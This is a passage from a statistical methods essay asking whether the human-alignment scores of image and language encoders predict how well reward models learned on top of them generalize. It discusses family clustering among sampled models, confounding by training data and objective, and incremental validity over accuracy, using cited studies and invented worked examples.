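Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, scored 569 image models from the same library on three sets of pictures. For the 30 image architectures among their 50 best methods, the average Pearson correlation with human similarity ran from 0.47 to 0.66. These scores suggest where the middle lies, but they come from the better models, so they don't show how the bottom five scored. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that some older, weaker models had alignment "near 0.5". If that refers to a Pearson correlation, it corresponds to triplet agreement of about 67%, well above the turning point.

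Suppose the middle group has a correlation of 0.5 and the low group 0.2. Triplet agreement is then 67% and 56%, respectively, and the capacities are 0.082 and 0.012. The theorem would predict that the low group needs about seven times as many labels as the middle group, but in the experiment the low group learned better. The U-shape in the data therefore contradicts the theory instead of confirming it, unless the bottom five models have negative correlations with human judgments.

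Squared distance from the average does not test the theory either. The average depends on which models are in the library, so adding 50 copies of a badly aligned model would move it. A proper test would fix the turning point at 50% triplet agreement in advance.

One model family may be enough to explain the lower arm. *Words are all you need?* names BEiT, a vision transformer, as a notable exception that has high ImageNet accuracy but agrees poorly with people. The list of 491 models includes four versions of BEiT, and the low group contains only five models. If, to take invented values, the four BEiT models averaged 36% on ImageNet-A and an ordinary model scored 10%, the group would average 30.8%, almost exactly the published figure. The lower arm would then mean only that BEiT is a good classifier with unusual similarities. *Words are all you need?* also describes EfficientNet as accurate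 but poorly aligned, and the list includes nearly 60 versions of it, so some of the five models could be EfficientNets instead.

A family could have low agreement but high accuracy if its vectors gave too much weight to irrelevant features, as in the earlier example of texture and lighting. It is unclear whether BEiT is such a case. Sucholutsky and Griffiths supplied their full results with the paper, so it would be easy to check whether the U-shape depends on BEiT by dropping its four models and recomputing the groups.

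### Learning tasks for people and networks

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) came closer to reward learning. Participants did one of two tasks with photographs from THINGS, the collection used for the odd-one-out judgments described earlier. In the reward task, 82 people saw 60 pairs of new pictures, chose one from each pair and then saw how many points each picture was worth. The points, from 0 to 100, depended on how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the picture was, and each person had to discover which. In the category task, 91 people sorted 120 pictures by the same kind of rule.

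Demircan and colleagues then had 86 neural networks learn the same tasks. For the reward task, they froze each network and fitted a linear function from its vectors to the points, refitting after every trial. This is a reward head on a frozen encoder, learned from a few dozen examples. Their main outcome was how well the learned reward predicted people's choices, rather than how accurate it was.

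In the reward task, seven networks predicted people's choices better than the features that determined the points. People make mistakes while they learn, and a network that makes similar mistakes predicts their choices better. A developer would usually prefer the reward without those mistakes.

A network's odd-one-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.54 with how well it predicted choices, partly because the measures of how metallic or food-related a picture is came from a model fitted to the same odd-one-out answers. The correlation was 0.45 for agreement with similarity ratings from a separate study, 0.28 for agreement with another set of human similarity choices, and −0.43 for agreement with a dataset of which parts of a picture people find important. Networks with more parameters and more training images also predicted choices better, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.52, so agreement with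 people was not obviously a better predictor than the size of the network or its training set.

CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, took the top six places in the reward task and the top seven in the category task. They had also trained on the most images. To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the number of images, Demircan and colleagues compared networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images. Some used CLIP's objective and others used SimCLR, which learns to recognize altered copies of an image without any text. At every model size, the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR networks did, and they also did better at the tasks.

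Surprisingly, the SimCLR networks were closer to the human-derived features that defined the rewards, yet they did worse than the networks trained with captions. Across all the networks, closeness to those features had been the best predictor of human choices, with a correlation of 0.71. This relationship reversed when architecture and images were held constant, although the comparison isn't perfectly fair because captions carry extra information.

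Demircan and colleagues also tested three sets of networks that other researchers had modified to be more human-like, and compared each network with its unmodified version. Harmonization trains a network to use the same parts of an image as people do, and DreamSim fine-tunes a network on human similarity judgments of synthetic images. Harmonization and DreamSim both made every network tested less accurate at the tasks and worse at predicting people's choices. The third method, gLocal, adjusts a network's vectors toward human odd-one-out answers while trying to preserve their local structure. It improved task accuracy for five of seven networks but improved the prediction of choices for only two. These gains are hard to interpret because gLocal learned from the same THINGS answers that defined the rewards.

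This is evidence against the idea that any method of increasing agreement will improve learned rewards. But the tasks were narrow, with every reward a linear function of a single feature. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the study would have missed an advantage that appears only after a distribution shift.

### 491 models as a much smaller sample

Even if the outcome had been reward generalization, the 491 models would provide fewer than 491 independent pieces of evidence. The list includes about 40 versions of a transformer called XCiT, which differ in size, image resolution, how finely they divide the picture, and whether they learned from another model's answers. If XCiT happens to agree well with people and also handles sketches well, that coincidence enters the correlation about 40 times.

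Sucholutsky and Griffiths report a *p*-value of 0.05 for a correlation of 0.089, which is what 491 independent models would give. How far this overstates the evidence depends on how alike the models in a family are. Let *m* be the number of models per family, and let *q* be the correlation between two members of the same family, first on agreement (*q*ₐ) and then on the outcome (*q*ᵧ). If agreement and the outcome are unrelated, the chance variation in their correlation is larger than for independent models by a factor called the design effect:

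1 + (*m* − 1)*q*ₐ*q*ᵧ.

The two within-family correlations are multiplied because a second model repeats the first model's evidence only if the two are similar on both measures. If versions of XCiT had similar agreement scores but unrelated accuracies, each version would be an independent test.

Suppose the 491 models fall into 40 equal families of about 12, and the within-family correlation is 0.7 for both measures. The design effect is then 1 + 11.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 6.5. The 491 models therefore provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the smallest correlation that is significant at the 0.05 level rises from 0.09 to 0.23.

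The last column of the table below applies this to the 18 published correlations corrected for ImageNet accuracy, one for each combination of three agreement scores, three test sets, and two ways of counting a correct answer.

| Within-family correlation, both measures | Design effect | Effective number of models | Smallest significant correlation | Published correlations that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
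| 0 | 1.0 | 491 | 0.09 | 16 of 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 244 | 0.13 | 12 of 18 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 129 | 0.17 | 7 of 18 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 75 | 0.23 | 4 of 18 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 48 | 0.28 | 1 of 18 |

If the within-family correlation is 0.7, only four results remain, all for ImageNet-A. None of the results for paintings or sketches remains, though those tests are the most like a distribution shift. The true correlation could be lower, especially after correcting for accuracy, which removes some of what family members share. Anyone with the full results could estimate the correlation.

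Unequal family sizes make the problem worse. If one family has 60 encoders, another has 40 and the remaining 38 families share the rest, a within-family correlation of 0.7 gives an effective number of encoders of about 50 and a threshold of 0.28.

Testing more versions of the same encoders adds little information. With these values, 40 families can never be worth more than 40/0.49, or about 82 independent encoders, however many versions each contains. Three versions per family, 120 encoders in all, would already be worth about 61, and testing the other 371 would add only about 14. That extra effort is small when a test means running a classifier on a folder of images, but large when each encoder needs its own reward, policy and robot trials.

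### Leaving out a family at a time

The simplest check is to remove each family in turn and recompute the correlation. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, did this with 20 image classifiers from seven families. The study tested how far an image can be shrunk before a classifier starts to fail, and found that more accurate classifiers tolerate smaller images (correlation −0.89). The correlation stayed between −0.91 and −0.86 with any single model removed, and between −0.92 and −0.85 with any family removed, so no one family produced it.

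His other main correlation was less stable. The image size at which a classifier starts to fail appeared unrelated to how much its internal vectors change as the image shrinks (correlation −0.003). Removing single models moved the correlation only to between −0.16 and 0.13, but removing whole families moved it as far as −0.43. An analyst who had removed only single models would have been too confident that there was no relation.

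*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar contrast with 162 models. Mahner and colleagues broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. A large family could make its own peculiarities look universal, so they repeated the analysis leaving out whole families. The new ranking correlated at 0.83 with the original. When they kept a random fifth of the models, the correlation was 0.97, even though this discarded far more models than removing a typical family. A random fifth still includes models from most of the large families, so it doesn't test whether the ranking depends on them. They also found that models with more of these shared dimensions predict human similarity judgments better, which is another reason to expect related encoders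 to have similar agreement scores.

Leaving out model families can show whether a result depends on one of them, as the U-shape may depend on BEiT. It does not give a correct margin of error, because each recomputed correlation is still calculated as if the remaining models were independent.

### Separating families from their versions

A multilevel model gives a better margin of error. It also answers two questions that a single correlation mixes together. Write *x*ᵢⱼ for the agreement score of version *i* in family *j*, *x̄*ⱼ for the family's average, and *y*ᵢⱼ for how well the fitted reward generalizes. The model is

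*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β*x̄*ⱼ + ω(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *u*ⱼ allows a family to be better or worse for reasons unrelated to agreement, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. The slope β states how much better the reward is in families with higher average agreement, and ω states the same for versions within a family.

The two slopes can have opposite signs. Suppose three versions of one encoder have agreement scores of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 and give rewards with 70%, 72% and 74% accuracy after a shift. Three versions of another encoder score 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, with 60%, 62% and 64% accuracy. The correlation across all six is 0.81, but a developer would get the most accurate rewards by choosing the encoder with higher agreement and then the version of it with the lowest agreement. Saved checkpoints from a single training run are the narrowest family, and a correlation across them is no evidence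 about β.

Deciding what counts as a family takes some judgment. One of the 491 models is a ResNeXt, a convolutional network, trained partly on a large collection of weakly labelled images. It shares its architecture with other ResNeXts and its training recipe with a smaller ResNet. The multilevel model can include a separate term for each grouping, but only if the sample contains enough architectures and recipes to estimate both.

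### Planning the sample in advance

Most of these problems arise because the experimenters used whatever encoders the library contained. In a planned study, they would choose the encoder families first, take one to three encoders from each, and fix the agreement score, the layer, the outcome and the analysis before testing any encoder. If they predict a U-shape, they should also state where they expect the turning point and include encoders on both sides of it.

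The study would also calculate how many encoders it needs. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent encoders. With three versions per family and a within-family correlation of 0.7, the number rises to about 170 encoders in 57 families. A robotics group that can test only 20 encoders should take them from 20 different families. Even then, the true correlation must be about 0.59 or higher for the group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

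Small studies therefore can't rule out a useful relation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared 17 image classifiers that resist deliberately altered images and found no significant correlation between their robustness and their agreement with human judgments, with six estimates ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. With 17 independent models, a correlation has to reach 0.48 to be significant, and these 17 come from only four broad types of architecture. All 17 were also among the most robust models available, which narrows the range of robustness and weakens any correlation with it. The result makes a strong relation among highly robust classifiers unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3.

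## Separating agreement from training data, objective and scale

Sampling encoders from many families gives a realistic margin of error for the correlation, but training data, objective or scale could still explain it. To learn whether agreement itself matters, an experimenter has to find out which of these choices affect agreement, then compare encoders in ways that separate the choices' effects.

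### Which choices move agreement

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relation between an image encoder's number of parameters and its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, and ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy. Because the networks in those analyses differed in many ways at once, the researchers also compared networks within groups whose members differed in only one factor. Odd-one-out accuracy differed substantially among networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network) but different training objectives. Networks with the same objective but different architectures scored about the same, although their ImageNet accuracies varied considerably.

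Training data also affect agreement with people, but a larger dataset does not always improve it. Networks trained on captioned images, or on very large and varied collections, agreed with people better than ImageNet networks did, most clearly after a linear transformation fitted to human answers. The caption-trained networks agreed about equally well whether they had seen 400 million images or 6.6 billion. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did.

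For image encoders, the training objective and the kind of data are the most likely common causes of human agreement and better rewards. If size improves rewards but doesn't affect agreement, it adds noise to a comparison of encoders without biasing it.

The findings differ for language models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a map of 128 objects from each model's 35,000 answers and scored each map by how much of the variation in a map built from human answers it explained. They related this score to each ingredient separately, then to all of them together in one regression that also accounted for differences between model families.

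| Ingredient | Relation to agreement, taken alone | Relation with the other ingredients held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) | positive | positive, the strongest predictor |
| Width of the model's vectors | 0.54 | positive |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | negative |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | none detected |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | none detected |
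| Training on images as well | none detected | negative |

The regression in the fourth row holds width constant, which removes one of the main ways language models get bigger, so we can't conclude from it that enlarging a model leaves its agreement unchanged. The number of parameters in a standard transformer is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples the size. Studdiford and colleagues report only low to intermediate overlap among their predictors, but even moderate overlap changes what the coefficient for size means.

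The result for instruction tuning has a different weakness. Studdiford and colleagues measured agreement by asking the models questions, and a model that hasn't learned to follow requests may answer badly even if its vectors are human-like. Agreement also had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following benchmark. A reward head uses only the vectors, and instruction tuning might have a smaller effect on agreement computed directly from them. The researchers call their evidence correlational and suggest training models that differ in one ingredient at a time.

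### Local intrinsic dimension

A common cause could also be a property of the finished encoder. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, propose one such property. Local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which an item's nearest neighbours spread out around it. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from an item to its *j*th nearest neighbour, the estimate from *K* neighbours is

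*m* = [ (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ log(*T*_K/*T*ⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the nearest *K* − 1 neighbours. The encoder's score is the average over all items. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 4.7. The second estimate is higher because in a space of many dimensions most of the room is near the outer edge, so neighbours tend to lie at similar distances.

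Yu and colleagues mainly studied ConvNeXt networks, a family of image classifiers. Networks with lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy, more closely resembled the most accurate network, and better predicted brain activity in people looking at the same photographs. The links were weaker but still significant when the researchers pooled 51 networks from four architectures. Larger networks and networks trained on more images had lower local dimension.

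Yu and colleagues write that local dimension can explain the links among these measures, but their evidence is correlational. Among the ConvNeXts, the logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, so local dimension could be a by-product of size. They also measured agreement with brain activity, not with human similarity judgments, and their measure of generalization involved no distribution shift.

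If the same links held for human similarity judgments and learned rewards, local dimension could be a common cause, with compact neighbourhoods both making an encoder's similarities more human-like and helping rewards generalize. It could also be a mediator, if making an encoder more human-like compacts its neighbourhoods and this improves rewards. Correlations can't distinguish these two explanations. If nothing else links agreement and generalization, both explanations predict that the two correlate overall but not among encoders of equal local dimension.

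Interventions could distinguish them:

| Change to the encoder | Result if dimension is a common cause | Result if dimension is a step on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its local dimension without using human judgments | agreement and generalization both rise | only generalization rises |
| Raise its agreement by some other route | dimension and generalization stay the same | dimension falls and generalization rises |

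These changes may be hard to make without also changing agreement. The earlier encoder has two coordinates that a person uses and eight for texture and lighting. Shrinking the eight to almost nothing lowers local dimension from about ten to about two, but also raises agreement. Shrinking the two useful coordinates instead would lower local dimension to about eight, but would make both agreement and rewards worse. Experimenters would therefore need to lower dimension in several ways before attributing an effect to dimension itself.

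### Fixing the architecture and the data

An experimenter can rule out some common causes by keeping them constant. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) did this with 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. The networks differed only in how they were trained, for example with altered images, a self-supervised objective, or adversarial training, which uses images deliberately changed to fool the network.

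Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether human-like biases explain generalization. They measured one of these, shape bias, with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. A network's shape bias is the share of its correct answers that follow the shape. People average 0.96, and most networks score far lower. The other biases were whether a network relies on coarse or fine detail, and which sizes of detail it needs to recognize an object.

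No bias explained generalization on every kind of test. Networks with more shape bias did worse on familiar images. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and stylized images, and not at all with accuracy on the other kinds of test. Networks that could use very fine detail, which people can hardly see, did better on every kind of test except adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper report that many correlations from earlier work disappeared once they held the architecture constant.

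Architecture may have caused those earlier correlations. But holding it constant also leaves less variation to study, and with 48 networks a correlation below about 0.28 would not be significant even if the networks were independent. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against strong relations than against modest ones. A network could also favour texture when classifying a bear with a clock's surface and still group ordinary photographs much as people do, so these biases are not an agreement score.

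Fixing architecture and data also leaves the training method as a possible common cause. The adversarially trained networks, for example, shared all their settings except the type and strength of the attack. As attacks got stronger, shape bias rose, while generalization first improved and then declined. Within this group, any relation between the two could come entirely from attack strength.

### Varying one factor at a time

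Researchers can go further with a grid, training an encoder for every combination of the factors. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) chose three values for each of seven factors, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained 3⁷ = 2,187 small image classifiers. They tested which of more than 40 proposed measures predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on training images. Their methods would work equally well for agreement scores and learned rewards.

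Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An overall τ mixes every factor together, so they also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one factor. They averaged these values over the groups for each factor, then over the seven factors, to get a score called Ψ. A measure based only on a network's depth would get a respectable overall τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

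Here is an invented grid of four encoders:

| Training data | Objective | Agreement score | Reward accuracy after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | class labels | 0.40 | 60% |
| narrow | captions | 0.50 | 58% |
| broad | class labels | 0.55 | 72% |
| broad | captions | 0.65 | 70% |

Agreement and reward accuracy rank four of the six pairs in the same order, so τ is 0.33. When only the data change, the encoder with higher agreement always yields the more accurate reward (τ = 1), but the order is always reversed when only the objective changes (τ = −1). Ψ is therefore zero. A developer choosing between objectives should ignore the agreement score or even prefer the lower one.

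The grid removes the influence of every factor except the one that varies. Broader data might raise agreement and separately improve the reward, and τ for data would then be 1 even if agreement had no effect on the reward. A high Ψ is better evidence, since agreement must then track the reward whichever factor changes. But it doesn't prove that agreement improves the reward, because every factor could act on both separately.

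### Testing whether agreement adds information

Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causation by testing whether a measure still carries information about generalization once the training choices are known. For a pair of encoders, let *A* record which has the higher agreement score and *G* which gives the better reward, each as +1 or −1. Let *U* stand for the settings of some chosen factors. The conditional mutual information is

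*I*(*A*; *G* | *U*) = Σ *p*(*u*) Σ *p*(*a*, *g* | *u*) log [ *p*(*a*, *g* | *u*) / (*p*(*a* | *u*) *p*(*g* | *u*)) ].

The outer sum runs over the settings and the inner one over the four combinations of signs. If *A* and *G* are unrelated once the settings are known, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the total is zero. Jiang and colleagues divide the total by the uncertainty that remains about *G* given the settings, so that the result falls between 0 and 1. They repeat this for every set of up to two factors and keep the lowest value, so a measure scores high only if no such set accounts for its link with generalization.

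Suppose that one encoder in each pair has broader training data. That encoder has the higher agreement score 90% of the time and, independently, the better reward 90% of the time. The encoder with higher agreement then has the better reward in 82% of pairs, which gives a score of 0.32 if we ignore training data. Once we know which encoder has the broader data, agreement adds nothing and the score is zero. If the encoder with higher agreement had the better reward in 70% of pairs where both had the same training data, and neither was otherwise favoured, the score would be 0.12.

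In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the highest mutual information scores came from measures of sharpness, which is how easily small changes to a network's weights spoil its performance. One scored 0.054, about the same as the true generalization gap with random noise added (0.050). The spectral complexity of the weights, a measure based on a well-known theoretical bound, scored 0.036, higher than the other norm-based measures, but its correlation with generalization had the wrong sign (τ = −0.54). Mutual information ignores direction, so an agreement score that reliably picked the worse reward would also pass this test. A study that uses mutual information has to report the sign separately.

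Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, raise the more basic objection that controlling for two factors still leaves the others as possible common causes of agreement and generalization. Suppose data, objective and scale each raise both agreement and generalization by 0.5 standard deviations, the remaining variation is independent noise, and agreement has no effect on generalization. The correlation is then 0.75 overall, 0.67 among encoders with the same data, and 0.50 among encoders with the same data and objective. It falls to zero only when all three factors are the same.

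But if the grid contains one network per combination of settings, conditioning on every factor makes the score zero for any measure. The settings then identify both networks in a pair and so determine which one generalizes better, leaving no uncertainty for the measure to reduce.

Training several encoders with the same settings but different random starting weights would leave some variation in agreement to analyse, but it may be small. If odd-one-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random starts and a standard error of 1.6 points, as it does with 1,000 triplets, the reliability of the differences between encoders is 0.25/(0.25 + 2.56), or about 0.09. A test with so little reliability would miss most real effects. Using the same triplets for every encoder would improve the reliability.

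### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues propose a different test, which doesn't claim to identify causes. It asks whether a measure predicts the direction of change every time someone changes one factor. They call each such change an environment, for example going from two blocks of layers to three with everything else the same. They trained ten networks from different random starts at each setting, which gives 100 pairs per environment. For a measure *C* and a generalization gap *G*, the sign-error in an environment is

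½ E[1 − sgn(*G*′ − *G*) · sgn(*C*′ − *C*)],

which is just the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. The final score is the highest sign-error in any environment. In the invented grid above, agreement has an average sign-error of 50% and a worst-case sign-error of 100%.

Each of the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested was wrong on every pair in at least one environment, although some did well on average. Noise is not a good explanation, because they had discarded environments in which the networks generalized about equally well. This left only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width.

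A single bad environment gives a measure the worst possible score, which seems too strict for most practical decisions. The breakdown by factor is more useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data in nearly all environments, but every measure failed in some environments where depth changed. When Dziugaite and colleagues left out one of their two image collections, some measures correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth. A robotics group choosing among encoders that differ only in training data could rely on an agreement score that had passed for data, even if it failed for objectives. The causal claim needs more than a pass on one factor, because an effect of agreement that reverses with the objective would be hard to use and even harder to explain.

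A study of encoders could combine the two approaches. Three data sets, three objectives and three sizes make 27 recipes, and five random starts for each make 135 encoders. If each environment compares two recipes that differ in only one of these factors, there are 81 environments, each with 25 pairs of encoders. Training 135 encoders is realistic only if they are small, so the researchers would also need to check whether the results hold for a few large ones.

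### What happened to fractal dimension

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these tests to fractal dimension, which measures how intricate a path a network's weights trace late in training. Earlier researchers had proved bounds that link a lower fractal dimension to a smaller generalization gap, and had found the expected correlations. Tan and colleagues trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update), repeating most combinations from ten random starts.

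For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the standard version of fractal dimension had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the generalization gap. But the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is known without analysing the trained network, had a correlation of −0.95. With batch size fixed and learning rate adjusted for, the correlation for fractal dimension was still strong at the smallest batch size (0.63), but at the other five it was between −0.08 and 0.22 and not significant.

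Tan and colleagues then tested conditional mutual information by shuffling the dimensions among networks trained with the same settings. The ten random starts let them do this while accounting for both factors in the grid. Across two types of network and six batch sizes on the digits, the standard version of the dimension showed no detectable link with the gap in 11 of 12 tests. They interpret these results as conditional independence, but that conclusion is too strong because each test used about 60 networks and could easily have missed a modest link.

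Most of the tests on predicting house prices did find a link. But for a second version of fractal dimension, based on the network's losses, the link was often in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The raw correlations were 0.67 and 0.78, while the adjusted correlation was significantly negative at 7 of 12 combinations of network and batch size. Mutual information alone would have made this look like support for the theory, because it measures the strength of a link but not its direction.

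Tan and colleagues also made some networks generalize badly by training them on random labels before the correct ones. In two of the cases they show, fractal dimension was lower for these worse networks, when it should have been higher. Researchers could train encoders the same way and check whether agreement falls along with the quality of the rewards, because a score that has only tracked differences in data and objective might not detect a failure with another cause.

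### Adjusting for a consequence of agreement

Adjusting for every measured variable can hide a real effect, as in the earlier example where agreement worked entirely through accuracy. Similarly, if agreement worked by changing local dimension, comparing only encoders with the same dimension would hide that effect, and a developer might abandon a method that works.

Adjustment can also create a relation where none exists. Suppose agreement has no effect on rewards and is unrelated to the quality of the training images. Agreement and image quality each change some third property of the encoder by 0.6 standard deviations, and image quality improves rewards by 0.6. Agreement and generalization then have a correlation of zero. Among encoders with the same value of the third property, the correlation is

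(0 − 0.6 × 0.36)/√((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.36²)) = −0.29.

Agreement now looks harmful because, among encoders with the same value of the third property, those with higher agreement reached that value with poorer images, and poorer images lead to worse rewards.

An analysis meant to estimate the total effect of agreement should adjust for the encoder's training data, objective, architecture and size. The developer chooses these before training, so agreement can't have caused them. The analysis should not adjust for local dimension, accuracy or benchmark scores, which are properties of the finished encoder, because any of them might be a consequence of agreement.

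## Whether agreement predicts anything that accuracy does not

An estimate of agreement's total effect on reward generalization should not control for accuracy. But a developer choosing among finished encoders usually has their accuracy figures already, so an agreement score doesn't help if it predicts reward generalization only because accurate encoders tend to score highly on agreement.

### The standard from psychological testing

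Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea of incremental validity to the psychologist Lee Sechrest. He argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use should add to what a case history or a short interview predicts, and preferably also to what simpler, cheaper tests predict.

In one example from hiring, tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance. Adding a work sample, in which applicants do part of the job, raises the correlation to 0.63 and the share of variation in performance explained from 26% to 40%. An employer can weigh that gain against the cost of running work samples.

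### Which accuracy the score has to beat

The easiest baseline to obtain is the encoder's benchmark accuracy, such as its ImageNet score, because it is usually already published. However, that score is the same whatever reward someone wants to learn.

The reward head's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training distribution is a stronger baseline. The developer has already collected the feedback, and fitting a small head on each of ten frozen encoders takes little compute. However, these comparisons may differ from what the reward will have to score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that a reward model used in reinforcement learning scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs may be misleading. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not have changed the rankings, and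 accuracy dropped substantially, sometimes to well below chance.

The hardest baseline to beat is accuracy on a small sample collected after the shift. Suppose that heads fitted on different encoders have true accuracies after the shift that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Accuracy measured on 200 shifted comparisons would then correlate at about 0.84 with true accuracy, and accuracy measured on only 50 would correlate at about 0.61. Few agreement scores are likely to forecast that well, and 50 comparisons cost less than most sets of similarity judgments. (The 50 comparisons must not reappear in the final test, or they would contaminate the criterion.)

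Agreement could still be useful when nobody can sample from the shifted distribution in advance. For example, a company selling robots for homes it has never seen can't collect comparisons from all of them, so it has to rely on what it can measure beforehand.

### Measuring the gain

Write *A* for agreement, *C* for accuracy and *G* for reward generalization, and *r* for the correlation between two of them. The partial correlation between agreement and generalization, with accuracy held constant, is

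(*r*_AG − *r*_AC *r*_CG) / √((1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_CG²)).

The numerator subtracts the correlation that would arise if agreement and generalization were related only through accuracy. Leaving (1 − *r*_CG²) out of the denominator gives the semipartial correlation, whose square is the increase in the share of variation explained from adding agreement as a predictor. Hunsley and Meyer suggest that a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution from the third predictor in a regression.

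Both formulas describe the encoders used in the fitting, where an extra predictor never makes the fit worse. If accuracy explains 31% of the variation among 20 encoders, adding a column of random numbers raises this by about 4 points on average. The developer should therefore fit two forecasts on some encoders, one from accuracy alone (*p*) and one from accuracy and agreement (*q*), and compare them on encoders from other families:

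gain = [Σ(*G* − *p*)² − Σ(*G* − *q*)²] / Σ(*G* − *Ḡ*)²,

where *Ḡ* is the average outcome among the encoders used for fitting. Suppose the first forecast misses three held-out encoders by 4, 3 and 5 points, and the second misses them by 3, 4 and 4. The squared errors sum to 50 and 41. If the bottom of the fraction is 100, the gain is 0.09. A useless agreement score will usually make the gain slightly negative.

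The right way to test whether agreement is a better predictor than accuracy is to put both scores in one regression and test the difference between their coefficients. Researchers sometimes conclude that agreement is better because only its coefficient is significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that this reasoning often fails, because chance can easily make only one of two equally good predictors significant. For some sample sizes, this happens more than half the time.

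### How an imperfect baseline creates a false gain

Westfall and Yarkoni warn mainly about control variables that measure the intended quantity unreliably or measure something slightly different. In their example, swimming pool deaths rise on days when people buy more ice cream, because both rise with the temperature. The two had a correlation of 0.49 across 120 simulated days, which fell to −0.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature. But when the researchers adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained. Ice cream sales seemed to carry extra information about drownings because they helped to indicate the temperature, which the ratings measured poorly. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false result was statistically significant 92% of the time.

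Measured accuracy can be a similarly poor thermometer. Suppose that a hidden capability makes some encoders better than others for learning rewards. It correlates at 0.8 with agreement, 0.8 with measured accuracy and 0.7 with reward generalization, and agreement has no effect of its own. The correlations that a researcher can observe are then

- agreement with accuracy: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- agreement with generalization: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
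- accuracy with generalization: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

and the partial correlation is

(0.56 − 0.64 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.64²)(1 − 0.56²)) = 0.32.

Accuracy alone explains 31% of the variation in generalization, and accuracy and agreement together explain 38%. The semipartial correlation for agreement is therefore 0.26, which would comfortably pass Hunsley and Meyer's benchmark.

As in the earlier example, where everything was due to training data, the improvement in prediction is real but does not show that human-likeness contributes anything beyond capability. An equally good second accuracy test would have added the same 7 points, probably for less money.

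Including more encoders makes a study more likely to conclude wrongly that agreement predicts something accuracy does not, because a larger sample detects the leftover correlation more reliably. In this example, a study testing at the 0.05 level would make this error about 26% of the time with 20 independent encoders and 82% with 80.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* compared 491 image models and controlled only for ImageNet accuracy. The corrected correlations were 0.07 to 0.36 for agreement and 0.11 to 0.24 for its squared distance from the average, though the squared-distance measure isn't directly comparable with the example. If ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the hidden capability in the example, a useless agreement score would still have a partial correlation of 0.24. At 0.95, the partial correlation would still be 0.11. An imperfect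 control could therefore produce roughly the published values even if agreement contributed nothing, but those values don't rule out a contribution.

ImageNet accuracy measures how well an encoder sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which is only part of what an encoder must do to support a learned reward. Testing on more images would not fix this. It would only reduce the random error in each model's score, which is already just 0.2 points or so with the standard test's 50,000 images.

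### Better baselines and sensitivity analysis

The simplest remedy is to average several different accuracy tests. The table continues the example, assuming that each test correlates at 0.8 with the hidden capability and that the tests' errors are independent. The last three columns give the chance of wrongly finding that agreement predicts something accuracy does not.

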